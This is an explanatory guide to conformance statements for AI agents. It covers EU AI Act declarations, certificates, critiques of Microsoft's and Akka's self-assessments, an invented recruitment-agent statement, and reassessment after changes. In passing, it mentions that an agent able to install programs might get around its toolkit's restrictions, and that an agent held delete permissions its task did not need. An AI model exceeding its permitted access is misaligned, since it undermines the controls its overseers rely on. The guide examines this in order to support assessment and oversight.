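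A claim that a system "meets" a requirement is much easier to disprove than a claim that it "aligns with", "supports" or "addresses" one, because a company can say it addresses a requirement that it only plans to meet next year. The writer should use "meets" if the evidence supports it, and otherwise state which part of the requirement is unmet.

Companies have two reasonable objections to publishing their gaps. An attacker who reads that an agent can delete records knows what to target, and a customer may choose a competitor that admits no gaps. Companies can address the security objection by publishing the unmet requirement, the severity of the gap and the deadline for fixing it, while sharing technical details only under a confidentiality agreement until the repair is finished. The commercial objection is harder to answer, but buyers can help by asking every supplier for the same list,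 so that candid suppliers aren't at a disadvantage.

### The EU declaration, CE marking and registration

The AI Act prescribes the conformance statement for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's page on Article 47, the provider must draw up a machine-readable declaration for each system, sign it physically or electronically, and keep it available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market. If other EU product laws also require a declaration, a single document covers them all.

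*Annex V EU declaration of conformity* and Bauer Group's *Declaration of Conformity* set out what the document contains:

- the system's name, type and any other reference needed to identify and trace it
- the name and address of the provider or its authorised representative
- a statement that the provider alone is responsible for issuing the declaration
- a statement that the system conforms with the AI Act and any other EU law that requires such a declaration
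- a statement of compliance with EU data protection law, if the system processes personal data
- the harmonised standards or other specifications that the provider applied
- the notified body, if one took part
- the date and signature

The data protection item is easy to overlook. In the invented recruitment example, the scope excluded data protection law because compliance with that law needs its own legal review. The exclusion is acceptable for an assessment against an agent specification, but the provider could not sign an EU declaration until somebody had done the review.

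The declaration contains little detail compared with the ten items above. Annex V does not require test methods, sample sizes or a result for each requirement, and it has no place to list open gaps. The declaration's strength is legal, because a provider that draws one up takes responsibility for the system's compliance and must keep the declaration up to date.

The provider then applies the CE marking to the system or, where that isn't possible, to its packaging, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* explains. Software can carry a digital mark if users can easily reach it through the interface. The mark is the provider's own claim, though many buyers take it for an official seal of approval. If a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the mark. A recruitment system goes through internal control, so its mark would have no number, and possibly nobody outside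 the company would have examined the system.

Registration in the EU database is even weaker evidence. An entry shows that the provider has reported the system, but not that an authority has checked it. Providers also register exempt systems, so a buyer who finds a recruitment tool in the database should check whether it is registered as exempt.

Bauer Group generates the declaration from one machine-readable file that also supplies the data for the CE marking and the registration. This keeps the three consistent, although a wrong version number in the file would appear in all of them.

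### What the issuer promises and who is liable

| | EU declaration | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Self-published statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Provider | Certification body | Anyone |
| Object | One high-risk AI system | An organisation's management system | Whatever the issuer chooses |
| Promise | The system meets the Act's requirements | The management system conformed, judging by a sample | Whatever the wording supports |
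| Who answers if it is wrong | The provider, to the authorities | The company for conforming, the certifier for its decision | The issuer, under contract law or rules on misleading claims |
| What to ask for as well | Test results and instructions for use | Scope and statement of applicability | Evidence for each requirement |

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, the certified company is responsible for conforming, and the certifier for gathering enough evidence to justify its decision. A customer whose applicants are harmed by a faulty agent would therefore normally pursue the company rather than the certifier. In its statement of applicability, a company lists the controls it has adopted from ISO/IEC 42001 and gives reasons for those it has left out. Without this statement, a reader knows that the company has a management system but not what the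 system controls.

A self-published statement gives a customer little protection unless the contract refers to it. A disclaimer telling readers to do their own assessment reduces that protection further, because a customer who didn't do one will find it hard to argue that the statement misled them.

The place where a statement is published can also give a false impression. The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR, a public registry that buyers use to compare suppliers' security. Dennis explains in *Agentic AI gets a trust mark. Does it mean anything?* that at Level 1 a supplier fills in a questionnaire and publishes it without outside verification, while Level 2 requires an independent audit against the Alliance's cloud controls. In June 2026 the Alliance added AIUC-1, a certification for providers of AI agents. Dennis recommends checking for both a STAR entry and AIUC-1 as a minimum. This advice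 is sound only if the buyer also checks the STAR level, because a Level 1 entry is a self-published statement.

### Microsoft's self-assessment, line by line

In April 2026 Microsoft published an assessment of its Agent Governance Toolkit, version 3.1.0, against version 0.9.0 of the Agentic Trust Framework. Before reading such a document closely, it is worth checking for a newer assessment. Microsoft does not appear to have published one, but the toolkit has changed. According to *Microsoft AI Agent Governance Toolkit*, version 1.0.0 came out on 4 March and version 3.3.0 on 27 April, so the assessment does not cover current releases.

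The document has several strengths. It opens with a disclaimer that it is an internal self-assessment and "NOT a validated certification or third-party audit". For each of the 25 requirements it names the relevant code, usually down to the file and function, and the code is public. It explains each gap and recommends a fix. Microsoft's *Compliance* page also invites anyone who finds a mismatch between a claim and the code to report it, citing the control's number. These features make it possible to find the mistakes below.

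#### The totals

The overall result is 18 requirements fully met, 7 partly met and none unmet, but the totals for each element and the detailed entries give a different result.

| Element | Partly met | Requirements concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | Declared purpose |
| Behaviour | 2 | Attribution of actions; baseline of normal behaviour |
| Data governance | 2 | Protection of personal data; data lineage |
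| Segmentation | 0 | |
| Incident response | 1 | Fallback to lower autonomy |
| Total | 6 | |

If 6 of the 25 requirements are partly met, 19 are fully met, not 18. The count of 18 probably comes from the gap table near the end of the document, which has seven rows. Six rows match the requirements above. The other concerns the .NET version of the toolkit and has a dash where the requirement number should be.

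That gap matters more than the arithmetic. Agents that use the toolkit normally prove their identity with Ed25519, a signature method in which the agent signs with a private key that nobody else holds and others check the signature with a public key. The .NET version instead fell back on HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a code, so anyone who can check an agent's messages can also forge them.

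The .NET gap is relevant to the requirement to bind an agent's identity to its credentials, which Microsoft marks as fully met based on Python code. If the gap counted against that requirement, the overall result of 18 and 7 would be correct, but the identity element would have two partly met requirements instead of one. So either the overall total or the identity total has to change.

The weakness may no longer exist. Microsoft's separate conformance page for the toolkit lists the .NET version at the Standard level, which requires Ed25519 identities. But the page doesn't mention a fix, so a company that uses the .NET version should check the code or ask Microsoft.

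#### The autonomy level

Microsoft writes that the toolkit meets "All 25 MUST requirements for Senior level", but in the same passage describes four of them as Principal-level requirements: data lineage, the reversal of actions and two kinds of limit. If those four become binding only at Principal, the next level up, then not all 25 can be binding at Senior.

Data lineage also has two different results. The detailed entry lists it as partly met, because the toolkit records what an agent did but not where its training or reference data came from, while the passage on levels lists it as met. The detailed entry is more credible because it gives a reason.

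The result for personal data has more serious consequences. *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), a page by the compliance company RuleMesh, lists personal data protection as mandatory at every level. The toolkit only partly meets this requirement because it looks for personal data by matching fixed text patterns. This works for a telephone number but could easily miss an illness that an applicant describes in a cover letter. If RuleMesh is right about the levels and a partly met requirement counts as a nonconformity, the toolkit does not meet the Senior level, or even the Intern level.

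RuleMesh's page also casts doubt on how much of the baseline requirement the toolkit meets. The page gives the minimum for a baseline of normal behaviour as 7 days or 1,000 operations, but the toolkit keeps its baselines only in memory, so an agent that restarts every weekend would lose them each time.

#### Evidence that answers a different question

Some entries marked "fully met" don't match the framework's wording, at least on the evidence listed. The definitions in this table come from the Cloud Security Alliance.

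| Requirement | Definition | Evidence that Microsoft lists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Clear documentation of who owns the agent and is responsible for operating it | A record of which agent delegated to which | A person or team |
| Explainability | Ability to retrieve the reasons for the agent's decisions | A reason for each policy decision | Why the agent chose the action |
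| Manual stop | Immediate termination in under a second | A stop function, a command and six kinds of reason for stopping | A measured time |
| Transaction limits | Maximum impact of one action | Limits on cost, tool calls and context | A limit on the harm that one permitted call can do |

Recruitment illustrates the difference in explainability. If the invented agent used the toolkit to send a rejection email, the toolkit could record that the policy allowed the email, but the applicant would want to know why the agent had proposed the rejection.

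A careful reader would record the four entries as "not assessed" until somebody supplies the missing evidence. These mismatches don't prove that the toolkit lacks the functions, because the code may do more than the document describes.

#### How gaps disappear

On the conformance page, Microsoft summarises the assessment as "25/25 requirements, Senior maturity". In the original wording, the toolkit "addressed" 25 requirements, a term that also covers those it only partly met. A buyer who sees only the short version would reasonably conclude that nothing is missing. Writers can prevent this by including the gaps in the headline figure, for example "19 met, 6 partly met", so that anyone who copies the figure also reports the gaps.

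### Why a conforming toolkit does not make a conforming agent

Like the toolkit's test suite, the self-assessment covers the software, not any company's installation of it. When Microsoft marks a requirement as met, it means the software provides a function that the company running an agent still has to switch on, configure correctly and keep working.

Many conditions for an autonomy level can't apply to a toolkit. Promotion to Senior depends on an agent's record at the previous level and on approval from its owners. The Cloud Security Alliance also requires availability above 99.5% and a calculation of the agent's return on investment. A toolkit has no previous level or business owner, so "Senior maturity" can mean, at most, that the toolkit offers the functions a Senior agent needs.

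*Microsoft Cited My AI Security Framework* (Woodruff, 2026) makes a similar argument. It praises Microsoft for being honest about the toolkit's limits and lists what the toolkit leaves to the company using it. The toolkit gives an agent an identity but cannot show who approved the agent or who let it see customer data. Its restrictions apply only inside the software, so an agent on a computer with broad network access may still reach things it shouldn't. An agent that can install new programs may also be able to get around the restrictions.

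Woodruff runs a consultancy that sells help with the framework, and so benefits if the toolkit isn't enough. Woodruff also overstates one criticism, that the toolkit doesn't monitor an agent's performance over time. Microsoft's assessment lists software that detects drift from a baseline, though the baseline is lost on restart. The other criticisms are hard to dispute because they concern decisions that no software supplier can make for its customers.

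Woodruff also describes a personal mistake that undermined a sound design. In a home laboratory, Woodruff built an agent with no internet access, a restricted workspace and a log of every action, but skipped a two-line setting that backs up the agent's memory. When the memory filled up, the system cleared it, and the agent lost the reasoning behind its security arrangements. An assessment of the components would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the configuration.

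An assessor can still save time by using the toolkit's statement. If the versions match, the file names show where to look, and the assessor can concentrate on testing each function in the company's installation. For example, the fallback entry lists a component called "NoOpPolicyEvaluator". A no-op is an operation that does nothing, so an assessor should find out when this component takes over and whether the agent can then act without any policy check.

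### Akka's attestation

Akka, whose platform companies use to build and run AI agents, issued a conformance statement for the same framework on 20 April 2026. Its chief information security officer signed the statement, *CSA Agentic Trust Framework Compliance Attestation* (Nash, 2026). Akka declares itself "compliant", with all 18 controls in place, and rates the remaining risk as low for 15 of them and medium for 3.

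| Item | Microsoft | Akka |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Toolkit version 3.1.0 | The platform and Akka's own agents, without versions |
| Standard | Framework version 0.9.0, Senior level | The framework, without a version or level |
| Exclusions | None listed | None listed |
| Assessor | Microsoft, without a named person | Akka's own security chief |
| Methods | Code for each requirement; no test results | Descriptions of controls and a list of documents |
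| Date | April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| Results | 25, one by one | A total for 18 controls |
| Gaps | 7, with fixes | 3 medium risks, without names |
| Validity | Not given | Annual review |
| Signature | None | Named, with an email address |

Akka does better on accountability, because a customer knows whom to ask and when to expect the next review. The attestation also covers organisational matters that the toolkit assessment barely addresses, such as a register of agents with their owners and a review board that examines new agents.

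The source of the number 18 is unclear. *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, 2026) lists 25 requirements, and a free self-assessment for the framework has 30 questions. A June 2026 summary by the Cloud Security Alliance describes the framework's five elements and four levels but no set of 18 controls. Akka may have merged some requirements or worked from another version. The attestation doesn't list the 18, so a reader cannot tell which requirements they cover. It does not mention reversing an agent's actions, halting the agent automatically after repeated failures or tracking where its data came from, all of which are among the 25.

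The risk ratings don't show how fully each requirement is met, since a fully met requirement can still leave a medium risk and a partly met one can leave a low risk. Nash writes that the three medium-risk controls have treatment plans but does not name the controls, so a customer can't judge whether they concern, say, the emergency stop.

Akka's statement also mixes the agents that Akka runs itself with the platform on which customers build their own. On the platform, human approval is "configurable", meaning that customers can choose to require it. A recruitment company that never switched it on would be running an agent without human approval on a platform whose provider describes itself as compliant.

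Most of the evidence is internal, such as Akka's control records, its agent register and the charter of its review board. The main outside document on the platform itself is a SOC 2 report, an audit report on a service provider's controls, which customers can read under a confidentiality agreement. The report covers the security and availability of the platform's infrastructure, but the attestation does not describe it as an audit against the framework.

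Akka's controls may be better than Microsoft's, but a reader can't tell from the two documents, because Microsoft's errors can be checked against public code and there is almost nothing to check Akka's claim against.

### A statement for the invented recruitment agent

The following sample conformance statement is for the hypothetical agent, and all its details are invented. A real statement would attach the full list of 25 results and the version numbers.

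| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | **The agent did not conform on 2 November 2026, because it could delete candidate records.** |
| Object | Recruitment agent, with its model, prompts, tools and permissions as they were on 2 November 2026 |
| Standard | Agentic Trust Framework, version 0.9.0, Senior level |
| Scope | Model, prompts, memory, all 14 tool permissions and the two recruiters who approve rejections |
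| Exclusions | Employment and data protection law, which need separate legal review |
| Assessor | An outside firm that the company hired and paid, and that did not build or configure the agent. Independence grades: principal 2, substrate 2, evidence 1, because administrators can edit the logs |
| Methods | Inspection of live settings, interviews, tests on a copy of the system, reconstruction of 59 random decisions, and 40 planted errors |
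| Dates | Evidence from 2 to 30 November 2026; issued on 4 December 2026 |
| Totals | 21 requirements met, 2 partly met, 1 not met, 1 not assessed |
| Permitted actions | Not met, major. The agent held five permissions that its task did not need. IT removed them on 3 November, and a test deletion then failed. Open until a review of new permissions in February 2027 |
| List of capabilities | Partly met, minor. The documentation listed 9 of 14 permissions. The list has matched the settings since 3 November |
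| Logs | Partly met, minor. The firm could not reconstruct 2 of 59 decisions, both from one logging outage. Backup logging due by 31 January 2027 |
| Data lineage | Not assessed. The model's supplier has not provided the information. Not mandatory at Senior level |
| Human oversight (additional test) | The recruiters caught 26 of 40 planted errors. The firm could not judge whether this is enough without a better measure of the agent's error rate. Until it has one, a second recruiter reviews every proposed rejection |
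| Validity | Covers only the configuration of 2 November 2026; new statement due after the February review |
| Signature | Name and position of the lead assessor, with an address for corrections |

The totals add up to 25, and the most serious failure comes first. Without that failure, "21 of 25 requirements met" would look respectable. The oversight result is reported separately from the totals because the framework sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. Including it was optional, but readers who care about the applicants would probably want it most.

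If the company doesn't want to publish a statement that begins with a failure, it can wait until the assessor has checked the repairs, then publish a statement about the repaired agent with the later date and fresh evidence. It can't keep the November evidence and change only the result, because that evidence comes from an agent that could delete records.

### Questions for readers of any statement

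Readers who have only a few minutes should start with the version numbers and the arithmetic, since neither requires technical knowledge.

- Is the object the agent that will actually be in use, or is it a toolkit, a platform or the company behind it?
- Does the version in the statement match the version on offer?
- Which version and level of the standard did the assessor use, and how many requirements does it contain?
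- Do the results add up to that number, and do the totals agree with the detailed entries?
- Did the issuer count any partly met, inapplicable or unassessed requirements as met?
- Are any of the partly met requirements mandatory at the claimed level?
- For two or three entries marked as met, does the evidence answer the standard's own wording?
- Did anyone test the system as installed, or only read documents and code?
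- Who chose and paid the assessor, and could the company have altered the records?
- What did the scope leave out, and would an accident there matter?
- Who signed, and does the contract make the statement binding?

If the issuer can't or won't answer a question about a requirement, the reader should treat that requirement as not assessed, whatever result the statement gives.

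## Reassessing the system after it changes

The sample statement for the invented recruitment agent covers only its configuration on 2 November 2026. By Christmas the supplier may have released a new model, an engineer may have edited a prompt or added a tool, and one of the two recruiters may have left. Applicants may have started writing their CVs differently, and the standard may have a new version.

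Version numbers do not reflect all of these changes. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become worse. According to the software company VirtusLab (2026), one user who had logged every session found that the number of files the agent read before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0. Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the software around the model, one of which had lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium". Because the changes were outside the model, a conformance statement that gave only the model's name would still have looked up to date.

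A system can also become less reliable when nobody has changed it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European regulation think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the provider of the first system recalibrates the scores, the alarms may become less accurate even though their own software is the same. An AI recruitment agent that depends on another program to extract text from CVs has a similar weakness.

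### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, defines this as a change that occurs after the system is on the market or in service and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the system's intended purpose.

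The duty to reassess a modified system applies even if the current deployer simply keeps using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which does not yet include the 2026 amendments.

The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected", but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page uses the wording "may affect", with a new operating system as an example. The difference matters because a provider often can't tell whether a change affects compliance without testing. A cautious provider would test after any change that might affect compliance, then use the results to decide whether it needs a new assessment.

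CERRE points to the European Commission's "Blue Guide" to product law, under which a manufacturer reassessing a modified product does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

#### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The definition of substantial modification can have a similar effect for other systems, because it covers only changes that were "not foreseen or planned".

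Providers therefore have a reason to plan broadly, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. But an assessor should not accept a plan consisting only of "we may update the model at any time", because it would count every update as planned when none has been assessed. A usable plan specifies the component that may change, the tests each new version must pass and the limits it must stay within.

CERRE's own recruitment example shows how much remains unclear. A retailer has a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If it starts using the system to evaluate employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. CERRE treats these four changes as less certain:

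- using the system for all the retailer's vacancies
- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications
- changing the scoring weights through the supplier's own settings page
- replacing the underlying model with a newer version

A sensible test for the scoring weights is whether the provider assessed the full range of settings it lets customers choose. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

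### Monitoring and expiry dates

Between assessments, providers of high-risk systems must carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs corrective or preventive action. They must evaluate whether the system still complies and draw on information from deployers, as Ferrario explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026).

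The Commission planned to publish a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That is three months before the requirements for recruitment systems apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* page lists the monitoring rules as in force since 2 August 2026, so providers may have to write their plans without the template.

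Certificates expire, and they are also subject to rules about changes. The AI Act and ISO/IEC 17021-1 set the rules for the two main kinds of certificate.

| | Notified body certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum validity | Four years for Annex III systems, five for Annex I products | Three years |
| Checks in between | Periodic audits of the quality management system | A surveillance audit at least once a calendar year |
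| After a change | The notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment | The company reports major changes to its management system, and the certifier may add an audit |
| Renewal | Reassessment | Recertification audit |

A new model in one agent does not normally affect an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers the company's processes.

The company assesses the fictional recruitment agent through internal control, so there is no notified body certificate with an expiry date. The company should set its own review date, as in the sample statement, which schedules a review for February.

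### A new model under the Agentic Trust Framework

The Agentic Trust Framework has no comparable certificate. An agent's autonomy level depends on its record, but the Cloud Security Alliance's presentation of the framework contains no rule for changes to the underlying model.

RuleMesh's page *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* states that such a change "resets the trust evaluation entirely". RuleMesh is not affiliated with the Alliance, so before applying this clause, an assessor should find it in the specification, which is in a public code repository.

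After a full reset, the hypothetical agent would need at least six weeks before it could book interviews by itself again, and at least 14 to reach the highest level. If the supplier replaced its model every three months and each replacement triggered a full reset, no agent built on that model could reach the highest level.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a design in which an agent gains permissions through sustained, measured reliability and loses them when its results get worse. A new version must pass an evaluation before release. This approach is less disruptive than a reset, but a new model could pass and still fail in a way that the evaluation does not cover.

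### When is it still the same system?

These rules assume that somebody can tell whether a changed system is still the one that the assessor examined. Ferrario approaches this as a philosophical problem about artefacts. A ship can remain the same ship after its owner replaces some planks, so having identical parts is too strict a test. Ferrario instead identifies an AI system by three things:

- its function, meaning what its designers built it to do
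- its trustworthiness profile, the list of requirements that define proper functioning, such as accuracy and fairness
- its trustworthiness level, a summary of how well it meets those requirements at a given time

The system counts as the same system if none of the three changes. The first two correspond closely to a system's intended purpose and requirements under the AI Act. Ferrario argues that the Act refers to levels of trustworthiness but has no method for combining measurements into one.

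Ferrario's main example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. On Ferrario's account, the clinicians are right unless the provider planned the changes in advance, because the new constraints and explanations alter the system's profile. Ferrario also cites a fall in accuracy, despite describing accuracy as stable in the example, but the conclusion about the profile does not depend on that fall.

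Ferrario proposes dividing the level into a few plateaus, such as high, medium and low, so that small fluctuations do not each require a new assessment. Only a move from one plateau to another would prompt a reassessment.

#### Testing the argument on a system that keeps learning

Suppose a version of the hypothetical recruitment agent learned every week from the recruiters' decisions, including their approvals of some of its wrong rejections. At the assessment, 2% of its proposals are wrong, and the provider has set the plateau's boundary at 3%. If each update adds 0.1 percentage points to this error rate, the agent crosses the boundary at the eleventh update.

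No single update looks important, since each adds only 0.1 points, or about one more wrong proposal a month. The provider would notice the drift only by comparing each version with the one assessed, instead of with last week's. A test of 299 cases also can't distinguish 3.0% from 3.1%, so the provider couldn't tell that the eleventh update crossed the boundary. The provider should therefore set a warning threshold well below the boundary.

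Ferrario's account works well in this case, because the function and the profile never change and the problem shows only in the level. But three difficulties remain.

Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one quality if the others stayed high, so an agent could become more accurate and less fair without leaving its plateau. The Act requires the system to meet every requirement, so each needs its own minimum as well. Ferrario's definition also requires the same level at both times. A system that improved enough to reach a higher plateau would therefore strictly be a new system, even though Ferrario recommends reassessment mainly for declines. The provider also chooses how to weight the qualities and where to draw the boundaries. Ferrario wants providers to disclose and justify these choices, but that helps only if somebody reviews them.

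Ferrario presents the account as a way of thinking about audits, and nobody has validated it as a compliance procedure. Its first two parts are still useful for quickly checking any change. If the change alters what the system is for or which requirements apply to it, the old assessment no longer covers the system.

### A procedure for each change

1. **Log the change.** The entry gives the old and new versions, the date, the reason and the person who approved it. The supplier's contract should require notice of its own changes and, where possible, let the company stay on a fixed model version.
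2. **Find the requirements it touches.** The assessor's records show which components each result depended on.
3. **Repeat those checks.** The pass criteria stay the same, and the company runs the checks on a test copy before release.
4. **Decide what happens to the statement.** Someone other than the person who made the change should decide.

CERRE suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. For a recruitment agent, a similar approach gives this list:

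| What changed | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or its settings | Sample of decisions, fairness ratio, attempts to manipulate the agent, planted errors |
| Prompts | The same, unless the model never reads the altered text |
| Tools or permissions | Comparison of permission lists, forbidden actions, stop test |
| Applications, or the program that supplies them | New sample of decisions, fairness ratio |
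| Recruiters or their workload | Interviews, time per review, planted errors |
| Logging | Reconstruction of past decisions, and the reverse test |
| The standard | Any check whose requirement has new wording |

If the checks pass, the company updates the statement with the new version and date. It suspends the statement if the change goes live before the results are ready. It withdraws the statement if a mandatory requirement fails and the company does not plan to restore the old configuration. Customers may have saved copies, so the company should leave a notice of the suspension or withdrawal where the statement used to be.

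### Three changes to the invented agent

When a company corrects a spelling in a message template, the assessor compares the old and new text and checks whether the model reads the template or the mail system just inserts it. If the model never reads it, one test letter is enough, and the company updates the version number in the statement. The comparison is still worth making because a one-letter change can reverse what applicants are told about their rights, as when "You may not request a review" becomes "You may now request a review."

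When the supplier releases a new model version, the company can run both the old and new versions on last month's 1,200 applications. Each might propose 900 rejections but disagree with the other on 120 applicants, with 60 proposed for rejection only by the old version and 60 only by the new one. Experienced recruiters can read those 120 applications without knowing which version proposed what, which takes ten hours at five minutes each. This shows which version is better where they disagree, but not how often both make the same mistake, so the assessor also needs a fresh random sample. The assessor also needs to repeat the test with planted errors, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Tests that used the agent's credentials without involving the model still count if the access settings are unchanged.

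Under the AI Act, whether a model update requires reassessment depends on whether the provider planned for such updates and whether this one affects compliance. A company's existing conformance statement remains accurate as long as the company keeps using the old version. If the supplier has already switched that version off, the company should suspend the statement until tests of the new version are finished.

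Letting the agent send rejections without approval may take only a single setting, but it removes the human decision that the oversight assessment relied on. It also changes the system's documented purpose, which was to propose rejections for approval. Unless the provider assessed this arrangement from the start, the change is very likely a substantial modification on both grounds. If 5% of the agent's proposals were wrong, 45 applicants a month would be wrongly rejected, compared with about 16 when recruiters catch 65% of the errors. EU data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

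Repeating checks can't keep the existing statement valid, because getting approval before rejecting anyone was one of the requirements that the agent must not fail. The company should leave the setting off. If it decides to turn the setting on, it must first withdraw the statement and complete a new assessment, with a scope that describes an agent that rejects people by itself.

### Continuous checking and periodic assessment

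Software can repeat some checks every night. Once IT has removed the invented agent's five surplus permissions, a short script can compare the live settings with the nine permissions that remain. If somebody adds a tenth, the script reports it within a day. A yearly assessment would find it after six months on average, and might miss it if somebody removed it before then. Such comparisons take little effort when the evidence is machine-readable.

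The script checks only what its author wrote it to check. If it reads the agent's own settings but not the rights the agent inherits from a group, it will report a perfect match every night even if the agent can delete records. It also can't detect that the recruiters have stopped reading applications. Fixed behavioural tests have a related weakness, because engineers who adjust a prompt until the agent passes the same 299 cases may improve it only on those cases. The company should replace the cases regularly.

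False alarms are another drawback. If each of 40 nightly checks raises a false alarm once in 200 nights, staff would investigate about six false alarms a month and might start to ignore all alarms. Ferrario objects to monitoring every quality separately for a similar reason and prefers a combined score. For an agent that can reject applicants, it is safer to keep separate alarms for the most serious failures, such as an undeclared permission or a letter without approval, and to review minor variations together once a month.

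Periodic assessment is slower, but the assessor can interview people, plant errors and ask whether the automated checks still cover the right risks. The assessor can also judge small changes together. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodically reviewing whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns about the extra burden. A company can do this once a year with little effort. If engineers have edited the recruitment agent's prompt forty times, and every edit passed its own check, the assessor should compare the latest prompt with the one from 2 November 2026.
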